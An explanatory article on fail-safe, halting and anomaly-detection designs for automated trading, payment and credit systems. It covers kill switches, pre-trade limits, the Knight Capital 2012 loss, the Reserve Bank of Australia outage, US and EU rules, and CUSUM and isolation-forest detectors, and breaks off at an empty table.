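# Fail-safe and anomaly-halting designs for automated financial decision systems

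## What these systems decide and what it means to fail safely

An automated financial decision system is software that takes or triggers a financial action, such as an order, a payment or a loan decision, without a person approving each one. Banks, brokers, card companies and exchanges run such systems because they are fast and cheap. Their speed also makes them hard to supervise, since they can repeat a bad decision thousands of times before anyone notices. Designers therefore build the software to detect abnormal conditions, stop, and pass doubtful cases to people. Engineers call a design fail-safe when its failures do little damage, and in finance, identifying the least damaging behaviour takes some work.

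Automated financial systems make very different kinds of decisions. When an investor asks a broker for 500 shares, an order router, which chooses where orders go, splits the purchase among several exchanges within milliseconds. When a shopper taps a card, the card issuer's payment authoriser approves or declines the purchase while the shopper waits. When a family applies for a car loan, a credit-scoring system estimates the chance of default and accepts or rejects the application by comparing that estimate with a cut-off. An LLM agent, a large language model that plans and takes actions through software tools, might read a headline about a company and sell its owner's shares in that company. LLM agents are recent but no longer rare. The US retail broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026 (Wang and Saxena, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*,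 2026).

A loan application can wait until tomorrow for a person to review it, and a card purchase can wait a few seconds. A mistaken order, however, may already have become a trade. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how institutions halt machines, Perez (2026) describes unwinding a completed trade as slow, costly and incomplete.

### From observation to restart

The safeguards on all four systems follow the same sequence: observe, detect, halt or defer, review, resume. Software records the inputs, the system's own actions and the state of the market. A detector compares these records with a threshold, the value at which it raises an alert or causes a halt, to find anomalies. An anomaly is a condition in the inputs, the system's behaviour or the market that nobody built or tested the system to handle, such as a frozen price feed or a router that keeps resending the same order. When the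 detector finds one, the system stops or sets the doubtful case aside. People then work out what happened, and normal operation resumes.

The response to an anomaly can escalate in stages. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sequence of restrictions for autonomous systems in general. A breach of a hard threshold narrows the actions open to the system, persistent breaches switch it to conservative rules, and a sustained high-risk state requires a person to authorise each commitment. Each step is logged with the state, trigger, action and reason so that reviewers can examine it. Under *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a proposal for governing markets of AI agents, full operation resumes after someone has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

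The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Payments Settlements Outage* (2026) describes an evening when several of these steps went wrong. On 27 January 2026 the bank's settlement system, through which Australian banks pay one another, received duplicate requests for 126 property transactions while under heavy load. The duplicate check missed them. The database correctly rejected the duplicates, but the rejection also blocked every property settlement behind them, and processing stopped at 19:32. No alert went off, and staff learned of the stop at 20:34 from the administrator that submits the property batches. At 21:35 they restarted the settlement processes without knowing the cause, but this didn't clear the block. Twenty minutes later they identified the duplicates as the likely cause and corrected them by hand, and they had fully restored the service by 22:24.

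### Halting a system and deferring a case

A halt stops some or all of a system's autonomous actions, whether software triggers it or a person orders it. A kill switch is the least selective way to do this, since it stops new actions at once and usually cancels pending ones. A circuit breaker pauses activity automatically when a measured quantity, such as the fall in a price, crosses a set level. Deferral is narrower because the system passes one case to a person and goes on deciding the others.

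*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) proposes two ceilings for customer-service agents that illustrate the difference between deferring and halting. Suppose an agent may grant refunds of up to $200 by itself. It defers a $500 request by sending it to a human approver while it carries on with other customers. The agent also has a ceiling on its total refunds over a set period, because many small refunds can add up to a large loss. When the total passes that ceiling, the agent halts and cannot grant any refund until people have reviewed it. Aldridge and Krawciw use the term "kill switch" for a rule that sends a single suspicious card payment to human review, which can blur the distinction, because under the definitions here that rule defers.

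Banks can decide how much an automated system defers to people based on the stakes. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes a scheme in which software carries out reversible, low-stakes actions alone, people check intermediate ones afterwards, a person validates any action above a threshold before it happens, and the system has no authority to take certain actions.

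In these terms, the Australian incident began as a deferral and became a halt. If the software had set the 126 duplicates aside and continued, a few people could have sorted them out while everyone else's house purchases settled. Instead, 2,759 batches settled only after the service came back, and 526 had not settled when the system closed for the night.

### Why stopping is not automatically safe

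The word "safe" doesn't specify what a failing system should protect, and the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes two cases. A *fail safe* system shuts down in a way that prevents damage to specified data, property and people, though the failure may still compromise security. A *fail secure* system keeps its secure state, though the failure may still do damage.

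When a financial system fails, a fail-closed design refuses actions and a fail-open design lets them through. A card authoriser that loses contact with its fraud model can decline every purchase, which stops thieves but also leaves honest cardholders unable to pay for petrol. It can instead approve every purchase, which lets both honest cardholders and thieves spend. An issuer might well mix the two, approving small purchases and refusing large ones until the connection is restored. Each choice allows some damage, but they distribute it differently.

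A system's safe state is the condition its designer chooses for it to halt in, to limit further harm. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to bring high-risk systems to "a halt in a safe state", but Perez points out that it does not settle what counts as one. He contrasts an escalator, where pressing the red button is generally safe, with a chemical plant, where cutting the power may cause the release the operators feared, so trained staff must shut it down in a set order. Trading systems with open positions are more like the chemical plant.

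A firm might buy $1 million of shares and plan to sell index futures to limit its loss if the market falls, only for a kill switch to go off between the two trades. According to *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), by the futures trade association FIA, a kill switch typically blocks new orders and cancels those still waiting in the market. The firm would still hold the shares, so if the market dropped 3 per cent before the system restarted, it would lose about $30,000, which the futures would largely have offset. FIA says a kill switch may let risk-reducing orders through while blocking the rest. It also wants exchanges to make cancel-on-disconnect optional. This service removes a trader's orders when the connection drops, which FIA recognises can increase risk as well as reduce it. Aldridge and Krawciw call a halt to new position-taking a low-cost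 default. That seems right if a firm's positions are small or balanced, but not if it is halfway through a hedge.

When a payment system stops, the harm falls mostly on people who had no part in the decision. Earlier on the same January day, an expired security certificate had disabled the Reserve Bank of Australia's service for exchanging payment files for 6 hours and 49 minutes. Banks use the service mainly for payroll, invoices and regular bills, and the bank's governor later apologised for the failure's effect on the timely payment of wages, as Tchetchenian reported in *Bullock sorry for RBA outage that stalled pay, settlements* (2026). In February 2025, the European Central Bank's payment system went down for about ten hours, delaying welfare payments to more than 15,000 mostly elderly and poor Greeks, along with many Austrian salaries and pensions, according to Reuters' *How Europe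 dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025). Both were breakdowns, not deliberate safety halts, but a late pension does the recipient the same harm either way. A longer outage would also have forced commercial banks to decide whether to credit customers on trust.

The European case shows what a partial safe state can look like and how little it can handle. Crisis managers opened an emergency channel for critical payments, such as those involving foreign currencies. Participants had to enter each payment by hand, and a few dozen went through while all other payments queued.

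Halting automated decisions is relatively safe in credit scoring, provided that the lender queues applications for human review. A one-day halt makes applicants wait, but few of them suffer much for it. Refusing applications automatically during the halt would mean wrongly rejecting a number of loans because of a technical fault.

### Four outcomes

Whether the system halts or carries on, it may be right or wrong to do so.

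| | Something is wrong | Nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **System halts** | Correct halt: no further bad actions, but open positions or unsent payments remain | False halt: lost business and waiting customers, with no harm avoided |
| **System carries on** | Missed anomaly: bad actions accumulate until someone notices | Correct continuation: ordinary service |

The same grid fits a single case, with "decline" in place of "halt". Aldridge and Krawciw use it that way for card fraud and assign a cost of zero to both correct cells. Zero is reasonable for one payment, since declining a thief harms nobody, but not for a whole system, where even a correct halt leaves the trader exposed and the pensioner unpaid. A missed anomaly can cost far more, as the US broker Knight Capital found in 2012 when faulty software flooded the market with orders. The harm a halt prevents must be weighed against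 the harm it causes, and both depend on the time of day, the size of the open positions and who is waiting for money.

Two quantities determine how often each outcome occurs and how much it costs. The first is the base rate, the share of all cases that are anomalous. It is usually low, so even a good detector produces many false halts. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent and a detector wrongly flags one honest payment in a hundred, it will flag about ten honest payments for every fraud it catches.

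Detection delay is the time between the start of an anomaly and the alert. A delay does more harm when the system acts quickly. A router that sends 100 faulty orders a second will have sent 1,000 after ten seconds. The delay can be hard to measure, because the start is often clear only in hindsight. In the Australian incident it was 62 minutes from when settlement stopped, or 85 minutes from when the duplicates arrived. Card fraud takes longer to confirm, because confirmation often comes through a chargeback, the reversal of a disputed purchase, and Aldridge and Krawciw put that lag at weeks. A monitor that learns from confirmed fraud is therefore often learning from payments made weeks earlier.

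### Where a halt can sit

A halt can sit inside the model, in the firm's own software around it, at the broker or exchange, or across a whole market.

A trigger inside the model measures the model's own uncertainty. Aldridge and Krawciw suggest using the spread of the model's internal scores before it produces an answer, or the distance between a transaction and the data on which the firm validated the model. These signals are available before any action leaves the firm. But they come from the model being checked, which can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

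The safeguards in the firm's surrounding software do not depend on the model's self-assessment. They include hard limits, soft limits and a kill switch. Hard limits block an action, and the person or model proposing it cannot override them. Soft limits raise a warning that the user may override. FIA recommends making the kill switch granular enough to single out one trading system, and notes that it can be separate from the trading application and available to both the trader and the person responsible for risk.

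Brokers and exchanges add controls that the firm does not run. FIA believes a trader should not be able to undo a kill switch that the broker has activated, even if the trader has access to the same exchange tool. An exchange can also act when the firm cannot. If the firm's network fails badly enough, cancel-on-disconnect may be the only mechanical way left to remove its orders. But an exchange sees only the orders that reach it, so it often cannot tell a reckless sale from the second half of a hedge.

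A market-wide pause stops everyone, including firms whose systems are working properly. For this reason, *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes tiered halts for AI agents, from slowing one unusually active agent to pausing all non-essential activity.

Firms need halts in more than one of these places because a stop at one point can leave activity running at another. Perez identifies this problem in AI agents whose parts belong to different companies, but it also arises in ordinary trading. If a firm shuts down its router, other traders can still fill the orders it already has resting at the exchange until someone cancels them there.

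## Limits that block an action before it takes effect

A pre-trade control is a software check on an order after a trading program has decided to send it and before it reaches an exchange. Payment systems have equivalents, such as a cap on a single transfer or on a day's total. The firm sets a limit in advance, and the software refuses any action that would exceed it. Such a limit can work even when nobody knows what has gone wrong, so it is useful against unforeseen faults. However, it must be able to stop the action, and several limits at the US broker Knight Capital could not do so.

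### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

In 2012 Knight Capital accounted for about 10 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders (parent orders) into smaller child orders for the exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed what went wrong in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

The router contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. A counter added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped Power Peg's child orders once the parent was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter earlier in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg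 on. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

The first signs were 97 e-mails that an internal system sent to staff between about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August and the market open at 9:30. The e-mails referred to the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not review them.

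After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending child orders for parent orders that had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and was short about $3.15 billion in another 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

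Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and they looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off Power Peg on those servers too. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5.

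### What each check catches and what passes it

**Size.** A size limit caps the number of shares in an order, its value, or both. It catches errors such as a trader typing 5,000,000 instead of 5,000, or a clerk adding two zeros to a transfer. A firm needs both caps, because 10,000 shares cost $30,000 at $3 each and $30 million at $3,000 each. But a size limit does not stop a large number of small orders. Knight's executions averaged about 100 shares, so a cap on single orders would probably have let nearly all of its child orders through.

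A **price band**, or collar, blocks an order priced too far from the current market. It catches a misplaced decimal point but not an unintended order at a sensible price. Knight had a band that kept an order's price within 9.5 per cent of the best quote at the time the router received the parent order. The band did not apply to orders that arrived before the open and were meant for the opening auction, such as the 212 orders. Even if it had applied, Knight could have bought a great deal before reaching it. In 75 of the stocks, Knight's executions made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of over 5 per cent, but the price moved by more than 10 per cent in only 37 of those.

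**Total exposure.** An exposure limit applies to what the firm holds plus what it would hold if its unfilled orders were filled. Suppose the limit is $10 million, and the firm owns $9 million of shares and has unfilled orders to buy $4 million more. A check on holdings alone would allow another $1 million purchase, and the firm could end up with $14 million. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits that didn't count unfilled orders.

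A limit's effectiveness also depends on whether it applies to gross or net exposure. Knight's long and short positions totaled $6.65 billion gross but only about $350 million net, because they nearly cancelled out. A net limit would have counted about a twentieth of the gross exposure. Neither kind of limit catches a program that repeatedly buys and sells the same share at a small loss, because its position keeps returning to zero.

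**Message rate.** A message limit caps how many orders, changes and cancellations a system can send in a given time. It catches loops well but misses a single enormous order or a slow, steady error. The cap must also allow legitimate bursts. Knight's router averaged roughly 1,500 executions a second during the incident, but it normally handled 1 per cent or more of all trading in US-listed shares, so a cap that allowed for its busiest days might have been too high to help.

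**Duplicate checks** compare a new action with recent ones and reject a match. They catch a double click or a payment file that someone sends twice. Defining a duplicate is hard. If a supplier's invoice arrives again under a new reference number, a check on reference numbers will let it through. Two customers' orders for 100 shares of the same company at the same price look the same but are not duplicates. When a router splits a large order, the resulting child orders look alike by design, so a check strict enough to stop Knight's router might also have stopped ordinary order-splitting. Duplicate checks can also fail under load, as the one at the Reserve Bank of Australia did in January 2026.

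**Output against input.** The last check compares what leaves a system with what entered it. If a customer asks for 1,000 shares and the router has bought 600 and has orders out for another 400, the check blocks any further child order, regardless of size or price. The SEC named this comparison as an example of the controls Knight's router lacked. This check best fits the Knight failure because the router averaged nearly 19,000 executions per customer order. A payroll department can likewise compare the total it is about to pay with the total a manager approved.

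This comparison doesn't show whether the input was right. After a weekend disaster-recovery test in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks kept using the test data when trading began on Monday, and its system generated automated quotes from it. Knight, which had no way of testing for stale data, lost nearly $7.5 million. Because quotes can be calculated correctly from bad data, a firm also needs to check that its data are live and current.

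### Outside the program and linked to order entry

Power Peg's counter was the right limit, but it was part of the program it was supposed to stop, so a change to that program disabled it. When a check runs separately, harm gets through only if the check and the program fail at the same time. Another part of Knight's order-handling system detected that the parent orders were full, but it did not pass this to the router.

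The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that many trading firms now run their limits on an internal server between their trading programs and the exchange. The server stops any order that breaches a limit from leaving the firm, whichever program produced it.

Advice from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, is less clear on this point. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) recommends writing hard limits into the algorithm itself where possible. This makes the limits harder for a trader to change but gives little protection if the algorithm fails. The same briefing requires brokers who give clients direct access to a market to run controls separate from the clients' own. A firm can sensibly set limits in both the algorithm and the gateway, but the gateway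 limit is more reliable. Likewise, a loss limit on an LLM agent is more reliable at the gateway than in the agent itself.

A separate limit is still useless if it cannot stop an order. Knight's unwanted positions collected in an internal account called the 33 Account, which had a gross position limit of $2 million, but this limit was not connected to the software that sent orders. Knight instead relied on PMON, a monitoring tool that displayed positions after the trades had happened. PMON generated no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. It also fell behind when volumes were high. Senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in the 33 Account at the open, but they could not quickly tell where the positions came from because the account held positions from several sources.

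A rough calculation suggests how much the missing link cost. Knight built up $6.65 billion of positions in 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds:

$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second

At that pace the 33 Account would have passed $2 million in about 0.8 seconds. The rate is an average calculated from the SEC's totals and does not appear in the SEC's order, and the positions surely did not grow evenly. But even if they grew at a tenth of that rate at first, a linked limit would have acted within about eight seconds. Knight lost roughly 7 per cent of the value of its positions. The same percentage would be $140,000 on $2 million of positions, or about $7 million if the block had come only after positions reached $100 million.

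Knight was able to build such a link, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. But linking the 33 Account's $2 million limit might sometimes have blocked a router that was working properly, because the account temporarily held several types of position. A firm can set an unlinked limit at almost any level because nothing happens when the total passes it, but it has to choose the level more carefully once the limit can stop customers' orders.

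### Hard and soft limits

ESMA treats hard limits, which it calls hard blocks, as mandatory for firms that trade by algorithm. It strongly recommends adding soft limits, which only warn the user, at lower levels. For a share that trades 80,000 times a day, a firm might warn the trader about any order above 2,000 shares and refuse any order above 8,000.

ESMA counts a limit as hard only if neither the trader nor the trading desk can release an order it blocks. A trader also should not be able to evade the limit by, for example, splitting an 8,500-share order into five smaller ones. Changing the limit's level requires a review that involves the risk and compliance staff.

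Hard limits have exceptions, because a firm may have a good reason to send an unusually large order. EU rules allow a firm to submit an order that its own controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the request and a designated person must authorise it. These checks are meant to slow the process and require a trader in a hurry to convince someone under less time pressure.

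Soft limits are useful for catching honest mistakes because they delay a valid order by only a few seconds. ESMA recommends that overriding one require some active effort, such as retyping the order details. People can still dismiss warnings too readily, as a Citigroup trader did in 2022 with an order that set off a flash crash in Nordic shares.

Soft limits suit automated systems less well because they rely on somebody reading the warnings, and nobody can read 1,500 a second. For a program acting alone, the limit must either hold the order until a person looks at it (deferral) or let the order through and send a message. The second option fails if nobody responds to the message, and Knight's staff received 97 such messages without acting on them. ESMA's answer is to send the warnings to the people who monitor trading in real time, and to alert them especially when soft limits trigger repeatedly.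 This can help them spot a developing fault, but a hard limit is still needed to block the orders.

### What US and EU rules require

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010, nearly two years before Knight's loss. The rule applies to brokers with direct access to a market, including those who let customers trade through their connection. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), the text of the rule, requires controls that reject any order that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders with abnormal prices or sizes and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must keep the financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a fast-trading customer cannot loosen them.

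The EU's equivalent is RTS 6, formally *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, which UK regulators also apply. It is more specific about the mechanisms. Article 15 lists the required pre-trade controls, including an execution throttle that counts how many times a trading strategy has run and, after a set number of repetitions, disables the system until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The regulation also requires a kill function for cancelling orders in an emergency.

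| | Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Size and price | Reject orders outside appropriate limits, singly or over a short period | Cap the value and volume of each order; apply price collars to single orders and over a period |
| Total exposure | Reject orders that would breach credit or capital thresholds | Block orders that risk breaching the firm's risk thresholds; count every order as soon as the firm sends it |
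| Message rate | No specific limit | Cap the number of messages |
| Repetition | Reject apparent duplicates | Disable the system after a set number of executions |
| Yearly check | Review, with certification by the chief executive | Self-assessment and validation |

Neither text literally requires a comparison of output with input. ESMA's briefing comes close. It says firms should apply size limits to both parent and child orders, and should check the running total of the child orders against the parent, specifically to prevent loops. That check would have covered Knight's fault. The briefing is non-binding, but it tells national supervisors what to look for. It also says firms should not rely solely on exchanges' limits.

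Both sets of rules let each firm set its own limits. The US rule refers to "appropriate" thresholds and the EU rule to "uncommonly large" orders. This is hard to avoid, because a limit that suits a pension fund's broker would stop a market maker, a firm that constantly quotes prices to buy and sell, from operating. A firm can therefore have every required control and still set them all badly.

In June 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 611, which governs the prices at which orders may trade, and to make conforming amendments to Rule 15c3-5, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026). The amendments should not affect the core limits, because Rule 15c3-5 mentions Rule 611 only in an exemption for brokers that route orders on behalf of exchanges.

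### How well firms apply them

Merrill Lynch had controls to block erroneous orders, but it set the limits too high. SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges* lists four hard blocks, which checked share quantity, order value, limit price and duplicates. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, the firm allowed single orders of up to 5 million shares, or about 63 days' trading, as Fox Business' *Merrill Lynch to Pay $12.5 Million Fine for Mini-Flash Crashes* reported. One order sent Google's shares down nearly 3 per cent in less than a second. In *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), the SEC counted at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014. Merrill replied that exchanges had cancelled most of the erroneous trades and that it knew of no clients harmed.

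FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, was still finding firms that had set unreasonable capital and credit thresholds and had not documented why they thought them reasonable, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*.

A limit can also be too tight, which blocks good orders and gives traders a reason to press for exceptions. ESMA expects firms to use quantitative data when setting limits and to take account of the type of algorithm, the instrument, the venue, and the market's volatility and liquidity. It also considers it good practice to measure the market impact of orders during the day and adjust the limits accordingly. Such adjustment is reasonable for a firm whose orders are a small part of the market. But a faulty program can create the volatility itself, as Knight's did, so a limit that widens automatically in volatile markets needs a fixed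 ceiling.

Firms must at least count how often each limit triggers. The count is hard to interpret by itself, because a limit that never triggers may be well set or, like Merrill's, far too high. Firms can check by sending an obviously absurd order in a test environment. If the order gets through, the limit is too high. ESMA expects firms to test a control before putting it into use, after major changes to the algorithm that runs it, and after any event suggesting that it may not work as designed.

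The FCA's August 2025 review examined 10 principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, and concluded that all had adequate pre-trade controls. Most had adjusted them to the type of algorithm and asset. The weaknesses were mainly in the people and procedures around the controls. Some firms had not clearly recorded who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff had a poor understanding of how they worked. At some firms, tests of algorithms in simulated markets were too simple or covered too few market scenarios. The FCA disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had required two of the ten firms to provide attestations, which are formal assurances that a firm will fix problems.

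ESMA and the national regulators found more mixed results when they examined pre-trade controls across the EU after the Nordic crash. Most investment firms had these controls, but their practices were "often divergent and not always robust", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025). That review led to the 2026 briefing.

These reviews are better evidence that limits exist than that they would work in a crisis. The FCA started from the firms' self-assessments and supporting documents, though it also requested data and met the firms. Knight's staff also assessed their own firm's controls, and in 2011 they concluded that the controls satisfied Rule 15c3-5. They had largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that they functioned as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012, five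 months before the loss, the chief executive signed the annual certification. He did not notice that, because of a drafting error, it certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule.

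## Detecting abnormal behaviour that no fixed limit describes

A credit-scoring system can go badly wrong without breaking any limit. If a software update makes it approve 67% of applications instead of the usual 60%, each loan is still within the permitted size, and total lending may stay under its ceiling for weeks. To catch such a fault, the lender has to compare the system's current behaviour with its normal behaviour.

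The comparison can cover the inputs, the system's own output (such as its order rate, approval rate or losses), and the relation between its decisions and their later outcomes. Watching only one of these misses some faults. For example, a router can send orders at its usual rate while using frozen prices, and a lender can approve its usual 60 in 100 applicants while more of those borrowers default than before.

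### Checking the inputs

The simplest input check compares the time stamp on a price or record with the clock and refuses to act on anything too old. The permitted age depends on the use. A share price from five seconds ago may be useless to a router, while a week-old credit file is usually fine for a car loan. A broken feed can keep resending the same price with a new time stamp, so the software should also measure how long ago the value last changed. Two minutes without a price change is suspicious for a heavily traded share but normal for a rarely traded bond. The old test data that one of Knight's desks used for live quotes in 2011 would probably have failed this kind of check.

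Corrupted data often have impossible or improbable values, such as a negative age or a salary in pence instead of pounds. Range checks catch the most extreme of these. Counting missing fields also helps, since a jump from 1 to 20 per cent suggests that a supplier has changed its file format.

False data can be recent and plausible, so the best check is to compare independent sources. If two price feeds disagree, at least one is wrong, but the firm can't tell which. With three feeds, it can use the median. If the prices are $50.01, $50.02 and $57.00, the median is $50.02, and a single bad feed cannot push it outside the range of the other two. This works only if the sources are independent. Three vendors that resell the same exchange feed will freeze together, and several news sites may copy one fake headline.

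### Why a fixed band fails when volatility changes

A basic detector records the usual average and standard deviation of some measure of a system's output, such as profit per minute, and raises an alert when a value is more than three standard deviations from the average. If the values are independent and follow a bell curve, about one in 370 will be outside this range by chance. A firm that checks once a minute would then get roughly one false alarm per 390-minute US trading day.

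Suppose volatility then doubles. The band does not move, so its edges are now only 1.5 of the new standard deviations from the average. About one value in 7.5 falls outside, and the firm gets a false alarm every seven or eight minutes. If volatility halves instead, the edges are six of the new standard deviations from the average, and a fault that moves profits by four or five of those standard deviations goes unnoticed.

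The usual remedy is to divide each value by a recent estimate of volatility, so that the band widens and narrows with the market. The band also needs a fixed cap, as a volatility-adjusted order limit does, because a faulty program may be causing the volatility. The cap causes more false alarms on the most volatile days.

### Adding up small deviations

The band also judges each value alone, so it is slow to detect a small, lasting shift. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total instead:

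Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k), with an alert when Sₜ exceeds h

Here xₜ is the latest value, in standard deviations above normal. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains the other parts. Subtracting k makes the total drift downwards when nothing is wrong. Resetting negative totals to zero stops a long quiet period from hiding a new fault. The best k is half the shift the designer wants to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

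The lender normally approves 60 applications in each batch of 100, with a standard deviation of about five approvals. A batch with 66 approvals therefore gives x = (66 − 60) ÷ 5 = 1.2. In this invented series, a fault begins with batch 4.

| Batch | Approvals | x | S (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 63 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 61 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 66 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 64 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
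| 6 | 67 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 69 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 63 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 68 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 66 | 1.2 | 5.1 |

With h = 4 the alert comes at batch 9, and with h = 5 at batch 10. No batch came close to 75 approvals, the edge of a three-standard-deviation band. The estimated start of the fault is the first batch after the total, S, was last zero. Here that is batch 4, so the lender can recheck the approvals from then on.

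The same method works for counts, with a different k. Dai and colleagues list repeated hits on a constraint among the signals worth monitoring. If a hard limit normally blocks two orders an hour and the firm wants to detect a rise to four, Bourazas's formula for counts gives a k of about 2.9 blocks an hour.

### How much delay fewer false alarms cost

The average run length to a false alarm is the average number of observations before a detector raises an alert when nothing has changed. A false alarm becomes a false halt only if the alert stops the system. A good detector rarely raises false alarms but alerts soon after a real shift. The published values below are for bell-curve data. Those for the simple band and for h = 5 come from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter. Those for h = 4 come from a 1982 paper by Lucas and Crosier, as reproduced in Knoth's *Compute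 ARLs of CUSUM control charts*.

| Alert rule | No shift | Shift of 0.5 SD | Shift of 1 SD | Shift of 3 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One value beyond 3 SD | 370 | 155 | 43.9 | 2.0 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 4 | 168 | 26.6 | 8.4 | 2.2 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | 465 | 38.0 | 10.4 | 2.6 |

Raising h from 4 to 5 makes false alarms less frequent by a factor of 2.8 and adds two observations to the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation. The CUSUM with h = 5 has fewer false alarms than the simple band and detects that shift about four times as fast. It is slightly slower for very large shifts, so firms can run both. These figures are for detectors that watch for shifts in both directions. The lender's upward-only version would go about twice as long between false alarms.

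After a restart, when the repair may have failed, the firm can set S to h/2 instead of zero. With h = 5, this cuts the average delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 observations to 6.35, while the average run before a false alarm falls only from 465 observations to 430.

If a firm runs 200 independent detectors, each with a run length of 465 and checking once a minute, it would get a false alarm about every 2.3 minutes. The published run lengths also assume that the data are independent and that their volatility is constant. Bourazas calculates that, for an upward-only CUSUM with a nominal run length of 200, doubling the standard deviation reduces the run length to about 15. If volatility is constant but each value has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, the run length drops to 38. The standard remedy for correlation is to forecast each value from earlier ones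 and apply the CUSUM to the forecast errors.

In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden studied how small a detector's worst-case expected delay could be, given a minimum run length to a false alarm. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, he showed that the CUSUM's delay approaches the best any detector can achieve as the required run length grows. Moustakides proved in 1986 that the CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) calls this measure pessimistic because it assumes the least helpful data before the change.

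The best achievable delay is roughly

log(γ) ÷ D

where γ is the required run length and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the data are after the change. For a bell curve whose average shifts by δ standard deviations, D is δ²/2. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds about 4.6 observations to the delay for a shift of one standard deviation, and about 18 for a shift half that size. Small faults take a long time to detect however clever the detector is. A CUSUM also reaches this speed only if the designer has correctly described both normal and faulty behaviour, and in finance the faulty behaviour is often a surprise.

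### Unusual transactions

A CUSUM watches one number, but a single payment has many features, including its amount, time, currency and recipient. An isolation forest uses all of them and doesn't need examples of fraud. It takes a random sample of, say, 256 transactions, picks a feature and a cut-off at random, and splits the sample in two. It keeps splitting until each transaction is alone. An odd transaction, such as a $90,000 payment among hundreds of small ones, tends to end up alone after a few splits. The program repeats this with a few hundred random trees and averages the number of splits. *Semi-Supervised Supply Chain Fraud Detection with Unsupervised Pre-Filtering* (2025) gives the score:

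score = 2^(−average splits ÷ c)

The constant c is a typical number of splits for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 transactions. A transaction that takes 10.2 splits scores 0.5, and one that takes only four scores 0.76.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each transaction into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error means that the transaction doesn't fit the patterns in the training data. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) sets the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of the errors on legitimate transactions, so one legitimate transaction in 200 exceeds it. A service with a million transactions a day would have about 5,000 false alarms in that time.

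*Machine learning for journal entry testing* (Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev, 2026) tested nine such detectors on accounting ledgers. It used real ledgers from four companies, with five kinds of planted anomaly making up 1.5 per cent of items, and a public synthetic ledger in which 0.83 per cent of items were anomalous. The table shows how many of the 100 items each detector ranked most suspicious were anomalous. The nearest-neighbour detector scores an item by its distance from the items most similar to it. The last row shows a model trained on the correct answers.

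| | 3,461 postings | 5,080 postings | 17,505 postings | 279,975 postings | Public ledger, 102,429 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
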